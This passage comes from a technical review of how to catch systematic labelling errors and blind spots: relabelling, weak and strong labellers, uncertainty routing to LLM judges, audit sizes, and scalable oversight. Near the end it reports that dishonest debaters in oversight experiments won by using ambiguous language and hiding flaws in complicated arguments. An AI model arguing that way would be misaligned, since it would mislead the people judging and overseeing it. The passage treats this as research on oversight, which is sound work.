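Relabelling everything takes a lot of work, so the researchers look for the labels most likely to be wrong. Their basic rule is to relabel examples with a high loss, where the label disagrees with the current model, and their full method refines the order in which examples are relabelled. In one demonstration with 30% wrong labels, active learning did worse than random selection with the same annotator. Adding selective relabelling brought its accuracy close to what it achieved with correct labels, using fewer than 250 labels including the repeats.

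High loss is a poor guide to which labels are wrong in a blind spot. In the bank's data, the examples with a high loss were the clerk's 90 random mistakes and the 20 refinanced loans with correct labels. Suppose the clerk relabels these 110 examples with the same error rates as before, and the new labels replace the old. About 81 of the 90 random mistakes are corrected, but about 16 of the 20 correct labels become wrong. The overall error rate falls from 17% to 10.5%, while the rate for refinanced loans rises from 80% to 96%.

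Repeated answers from one person are also rarely independent. Shafir and colleagues expect an annotator to repeat a mistake on the same example, so their noise-aware sampling asks about a similar example instead. The method builds on selection rules that pick examples representing many unlabelled neighbours and then treat those neighbours as covered. After each small batch, a filter flags labels that may be wrong. One version of the filter trains several linear models on different parts of the labelled data and flags a label if fewer than half of them predict it. The method then treats the neighbourhood of a flagged example as uncovered, so the selection rule can pick another example from it.

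This improved accuracy on image data with simulated errors, even when every method compared had a perfect filter. The gain was small on CIFAR-100 with crowd workers' labels, 40% of which were wrong. In a blind spot, the neighbouring example will probably get the same wrong label, and the filter, like Rehbein and Ruppenhofer's, will probably accept both.

Some items have more than one reasonable label. The story about gloomy currency traders, for example, could count as either world or business news. Gruber and colleagues note that relabelling methods treat any disagreement as a mistake. One approach they describe asks annotators to explain their labels, then has a second round of judging whether those explanations are valid. Unlike a vote count, this can separate a mistake from a defensible choice.

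### Learning where a cheap labeller goes wrong

A developer who can afford only a few labels from a better source has to choose which examples to use them on. In *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) give the example of medical images, which a physician labels accurately at a high price and a medical resident labels cheaply with some mistakes. The aim is to match the physician's labels while consulting the physician as little as possible.

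Their algorithm is a form of disagreement-based learning, so it needs labels only where the surviving classifiers disagree. In each round, it draws random examples from that region and has both the resident and the physician label them. It uses these pairs of labels to train a second model, the difference classifier, to predict where their labels will differ. For each later query, the physician supplies the label if the difference classifier predicts a difference, and the resident supplies it otherwise.

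When the difference classifier raises a false alarm, the physician is sent an example that the resident would have labelled correctly, which only wastes money. When it misses a difference, the resident's wrong label goes into the training data. If such misses persist, the learner can settle on the wrong classifier no matter how many labels it collects.

In the four-group example, suppose the resident labels all of group 2 negative and the physician would label it positive. If the difference classifier flags the whole group, the learner gets the physician's labels and chooses the better threshold. If the classifier misses more than a quarter of the group, the resident's remaining wrong labels make the worse threshold look better.

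Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore train the difference classifier to flag as few examples as possible while keeping misses rare. If the learner aims for an excess error of $\varepsilon$ and the region of disagreement contains a share $\phi$ of the data, misses may make up only a small multiple of $\varepsilon/\phi$ of that region. This limits the wrong labels from misses to a small multiple of $\varepsilon$ over the whole population. Training on this region alone also reduces the number of doubly labelled examples by a factor of about $1/\phi$, or ten if the region holds a tenth of the data. But the constants are too large for practical use. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, $\phi = 10\%$ and a very simple difference classifier, the formula requires more than ten million examples.

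In the worst case, the learner needs as many of the physician's labels as it would without the resident. It needs fewer only if the resident is right about a fair share of the examples near the boundary. The theory also assumes that the developer knows a class of models containing a difference classifier that rarely misses a disagreement between the resident and the physician.

Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, drop that assumption. Their method starts from the weak labels and corrects them with strong labels bought at random. Let $w$ be the weak label, $y$ the strong label, $p$ the probability of buying the strong label, and $Q$ equal to 1 if the learner buys it and 0 if not. The estimated loss of classifier $h$ on an example is

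$$\mathbf{1}\{h \neq w\} + \frac{Q}{p}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{h \neq y\} - \mathbf{1}\{h \neq w\}\Big).$$

Since $Q$ has mean $p$, the weak label cancels out on average and leaves $\mathbf{1}\{h \neq y\}$. If the weak label is correct, the correction is zero, so it adds no noise.

Suppose a thousand points arrive in the four-group proportions, the weak labeller mislabels only group 2, and the learner buys strong labels for a random tenth of the points. Measured against the weak labels alone, the better threshold makes 75 errors and the worse one makes none. About five strong labels fall in group 2, and each lowers the better threshold's error count by ten and raises the worse one's by ten. Five such labels give the true totals of 25 and 50. But in about a quarter of runs, three or fewer strong labels fall in group 2, and the learner still chooses the worse threshold.

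Chen and colleagues also test the weak labeller at the start of each block of data and stop using it if it doesn't help, so even a completely misleading one raises the number of strong labels by at most a constant factor. The analysis works best when the weak labeller's error rate is similar throughout the region of disagreement. If the labeller instead has a small blind spot in an otherwise reliable region, the developer has to either collect more strong labels to allow for it or accept a noisier estimate.

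### Sending uncertain examples to a better source

Other methods use uncertainty to decide who should label an example. OLAS, designed by Ahadi and colleagues, assigns each chosen example to one of several labellers with different skills. They prove that the worst expected error is lowest when the most uncertain example goes to the most accurate labeller, the next most uncertain to the next available place, and so on. This holds whenever errors become more likely as uncertainty rises and less likely as skill rises. OLAS also rejects any pairing of example and labeller whose expected error exceeds a cap.

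In simulations, OLAS scored 0.778 on the heart-disease data under the milder error rule, while none of the seven other methods exceeded 0.404. But OLAS was given the true error rule, and its cap was set at 0.2, the threshold at which a simulated label became wrong, so it could avoid almost every wrong label. For the music clips, Ahadi and colleagues had to estimate the error model and the cap from 140 clips with known genres, and OLAS no longer came first.

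OLAS sends the examples the learner is most confident about to the least accurate labellers. If the learner has picked up the clerk's habit of filing refinanced loans as mortgages, it will be confident about those loans, so OLAS will send them to the least accurate labellers, if it selects them at all.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) has the learner decide whether a better source is worth its price. At each step the learner either takes an action, whose value it can't observe, or pays one of several teachers to compare two outcomes. The teachers share the same values but differ in reliability $\beta$. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each outcome's value multiplied by $\beta$. A teacher with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost always chooses the better outcome. The learner plans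 several steps ahead, weighing what it might learn from an answer against the cost.

A less reliable teacher is sometimes more useful. A nearly perfect teacher shows which outcome is better but not by how much. A teacher with $\beta = 0.5$ prefers the better outcome 73% of the time when the gap is 2 and 88% when it is 4, so the learner can estimate the gap from repeated answers.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated tasks in which a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors how relevant different kinds of paper are. The method earned more reward than methods that first gathered feedback for a fixed period, and it did better when it could choose the professor than when it was assigned one at random. In a second simulation, the sources of feedback were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test for COVID-19, and the method identified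 the best vaccine using few expensive tests.

The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent blind spots, because it assumes that no teacher prefers the worse outcome more than half the time. If a real teacher preferred the worse outcome 70% of the time, the learner would treat the answers as evidence that this outcome was better. Freedman and colleagues also warn that biased estimates of reliability could lead the learner to consult some groups of people less often and miss their perspectives.

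Reward models can use a stronger judge in a similar way. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a fast reward model compares pairs of answers and passes the pairs it is uncertain about to a slower language model that reasons before it decides. On a hard set of comparisons designed to test for bias towards style, one leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time.

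The uncertainty in this method measures how unlike the training data a pair is, not how close the two answers' scores are. A stronger judge can help with unfamiliar material, but it may add little when two answers are nearly tied because people's tastes differ. The reward model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty. For the same number of calls to the judge, choosing pairs by uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random, both on benchmarks and in the language models trained with the resulting rewards.

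Pairs below the uncertainty threshold never reach the judge. If raters consistently preferred the wrong answer to a common kind of question, the reward model will have seen many such pairs and be confident about them. Suppose it compares 1,000 pairs:

| Kind of pair | Number | Wrong | Corrected by routing the 200 most uncertain | Corrected by routing 200 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 60 | 60 | 12 |
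| Familiar, ordinary | 700 | 35 | 0 | 7 |
| Familiar, blind spot | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

The counts in the table are for a judge that is always right. Routing by uncertainty corrects 60 errors and random routing corrects only 39, so routing by uncertainty is better for correcting as many errors as possible. But it corrects none of the errors in the blind spot and gives the developer no sign that the blind spot exists. Reserving 50 of the 200 calls for randomly chosen pairs would find about five of those errors.

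The four methods in this group rely on different information and miss different errors:

| Method | When the better source gets an example | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong labellers | when a model predicts that the two would differ | differences the model fails to predict |
| Assignment by skill | when the learner is uncertain | mistakes the learner has confidently copied |
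| Teacher selection | when the expected information is worth the price | mistakes a teacher makes more often than not |
| Routing by uncertainty | when the example is unlike the training data | confident mistakes on familiar examples |

### How large an audit has to be

An audit avoids these gaps by giving every example a known chance of selection, whatever the learner or supervisor believes about it. A more reliable source then labels the sample. In a simple random audit of $n$ examples, the chance of finding at least one error from a blind spot is

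$$1-(1-s)^n,$$

where $s$ is the share of all examples that are in the blind spot and have wrong labels. For a 95% chance, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-s)$, or roughly $3/s$.

| Blind spot's share of the data | Examples needed if the supervisor is always wrong there | Examples needed if it is wrong 60% of the time there |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

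The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 299 labels are enough to check for a 1% blind spot whether there are ten thousand complaints or ten million. If an audit of 299 examples finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the labels are wrong. But the labels could still be wrong for every example from a group that makes up 0.5% of the data.

Recognizing a blind spot also takes more than finding one error from it. If the supervisor makes ordinary mistakes on 5% of examples, an audit of 299 examples will find about 15 of those mistakes and about three errors from a 1% blind spot. Finding at least three errors from the blind spot with 95% probability takes about 630 examples, and someone then has to notice what the three have in common. A developer who already suspects a particular group needs far fewer examples. If that group is a tenth of the data and contains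 the whole blind spot, the blind spot makes up 10% of the group, and 29 examples from it are enough to find at least one error with the same probability.

The people checking the labels can miss errors too. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on AI control and alignment, points out that human auditors may struggle to stay attentive when nearly all the work they see is correct. If an auditor misses 30% of errors, the number of examples needed to audit for a 1% blind spot rises from 299 to 427.

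Measuring an exposure ratio takes two audits, one of the selected examples and one of the whole population. In Totakura and colleagues' news data, the error rate was about 34% under entropy sampling and 29% under random selection. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 1,350 examples per audit. This is often more than the whole labelling budget of an active-learning experiment, so small studies can easily miss such a difference.

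### Auditing when nobody knows the whole answer

Some questions are too broad for any one auditor. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses specialists who can rule out answers. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

For each multiple-choice question with $K$ options, the method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. A "yes" supplies the right answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong option. Let $q$ be the share of questions in the second group on which the AI system avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. When the system is wrong, it has a chance of $1/(K-1)$ of having picked exactly that option, so its accuracy is

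$$A = (K-1)\,q-(K-2).$$

With four options per question, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time is right on about 70% of the questions. This estimate is noisier than one from full answers. At 70% accuracy, it takes about 386 ruled-out options to match the precision of 100 full answers, or about 1,240 with ten options per question.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on finance and medical benchmarks. They also used it to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining language models into an agent, which improved the agent's performance. The estimate draws on information that no single supervisor has, but it relies on each specialist being right within a narrow field, so a cardiologist's mistakes about cardiology would still distort it.

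### Correcting averages with imperfect auditors

In many projects the audit labels come from ordinary coders, and an expert reviews only some of them. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, combine three levels of information. A classifier scores every item, two people label a random sample, and an expert adjudicates a random part of that sample. The researcher sets the selection probability at each level and so knows it exactly.

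The correction works from the expert outwards. Let $\hat\mu$ be a model's prediction of the expert's label, based on the classifier's score, the two human labels and other features. Let $A$ be the expert's actual label, $\rho$ the probability that the expert sees the item, and $V$ equal to 1 if the expert sees it and 0 if not. Each item in the human-labelled sample gets the value

$$\hat M = \hat\mu + \frac{V}{\rho}\,(A-\hat\mu).$$

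Suppose both coders call a comment harmless, the model predicts a 10% chance that it is offensive, and the expert reviews one in ten such comments. An unreviewed comment gets the value 0.1, while a reviewed one gets 9.1 if the expert finds it offensive and −0.9 if not. The average of these values is the share of comments that the expert would call offensive, even if the 10% prediction is badly wrong, though the individual values are not meaningful. A second correction of the same form, with $\hat M$ in place of the expert's label, extends the result from the sample to all items. Both corrections are versions of importance weighting.

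The probability $\rho$ of expert review must be above zero even when the coders agree. Many projects send only disagreements to an expert, which saves money, but the expert never sees a unanimous mistake. In the news data of Totakura and colleagues, any item to which every worker gave the same wrong label would go uncorrected. Chew and Williams let the expert review disagreements more often than agreements, as long as agreements have some chance of review.

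In the simulations, coders labelled 10% of 50,000 items and the expert reviewed between a tenth and a quarter of those. Other tests used comments from Wikipedia discussions. When the coders' labels contained useful information, the typical error of the estimates was 10–17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. Reaching that precision with the expert alone would take roughly 23–45% more expert labels. The confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

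The method corrects averages and regression results rather than individual labels. It could show that a learner's accuracy is lower for women than it appears from the supervisor's labels, but it doesn't identify which women's labels are wrong. It also treats the expert's answers as correct, so the expert's systematic errors remain.

### Searching for confident mistakes

A random audit needs nearly 3,000 labels to find a blind spot that covers 0.1% of the data, so it makes sense to look first where confident mistakes are likely. CoAct checks confident answers to problems unlike any that the checker has confirmed the model solved correctly, and most of the answers it flagged were wrong. Another option is to compare the learner with a model trained on labels from a different source and check the examples on which both are confident but disagree.

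Suppose the two models disagree on 10% of the data, and those disagreements include four-fifths of a blind spot that covers 1% of all examples. Errors from the blind spot then make up 8% of the disagreements, and checking 36 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A random audit would need 299 checks for the same chance. But the two models share the remaining fifth of the blind spot, which makes up about 0.2% of the examples on which they agree. A 95% chance of finding an error there would take about 1,350 checks.

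A directed search can therefore find some blind spots with few checks, but when it finds none, there may still be mistakes that both models make. The error rate among the checked examples also overstates the overall rate, because the search targets examples where errors are concentrated. The developer can manage both problems by drawing most checks from the disagreements and some from everything else, with known probabilities. The developer can then use Chew and Williams's weights to estimate the overall error rate.

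### Proposals for systematic human error

For advanced AI systems, there may be no source of information more reliable than the people who supply the training signal. The Alignment Project lists systematic human error among the problems it wants to fund research on. It considers a case where the model knows more about the task than its raters, who have cognitive biases, limited attention and moral blind spots. It assumes that the outputs have some true quality that could be known in principle, even if the raters can't see it immediately.

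The Alignment Project asks whether giving more weight to confident ratings or pooling several people's ratings would help. Both should work for hard cases if people know when they are guessing. In a blind spot, pooling gives results like those in the right-hand column of the majority-vote table, and confidence weighting makes matters worse if the mistaken raters are surer than the others. A variant gives less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, but identifying them requires a small audit of the raters, using questions with known answers.

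If raters discuss a case before rating it, one who knows a relevant fact can tell the rest, which a vote doesn't allow. Discussion also makes their ratings less independent, so agreement afterward is weaker evidence than the same agreement without discussion. Giving raters more time to reflect might also help, but they would be able to provide fewer ratings.

AI assistants could supply facts that the raters lack, even if the assistants are weaker than the model being trained. But raters may ignore good advice or follow bad advice too readily, so how they would use the assistants is an open question. An assistant that shares a misconception with the raters would also make them more confident in it.

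Debate uses the stronger model's knowledge. One copy of the model defends an answer, another tries to expose its flaws, and a person judges. This can work when a mistake is easier to recognize than to find. For example, someone who accepts −2 as a solution to $\sqrt{x+6}=x$ can see the mistake in seconds once a critic suggests substituting −2 into the equation.

Longer arguments are harder to judge. In OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making complicated arguments with flaws that were hard to locate. Researchers proposed cross-examination to address the ambiguity, but more recent human experiments haven't used it. A newer protocol, prover–estimator debate, has theoretical results on when debaters can avoid the problem of hidden flaws. The Alignment Project lists testing it with people as future work.
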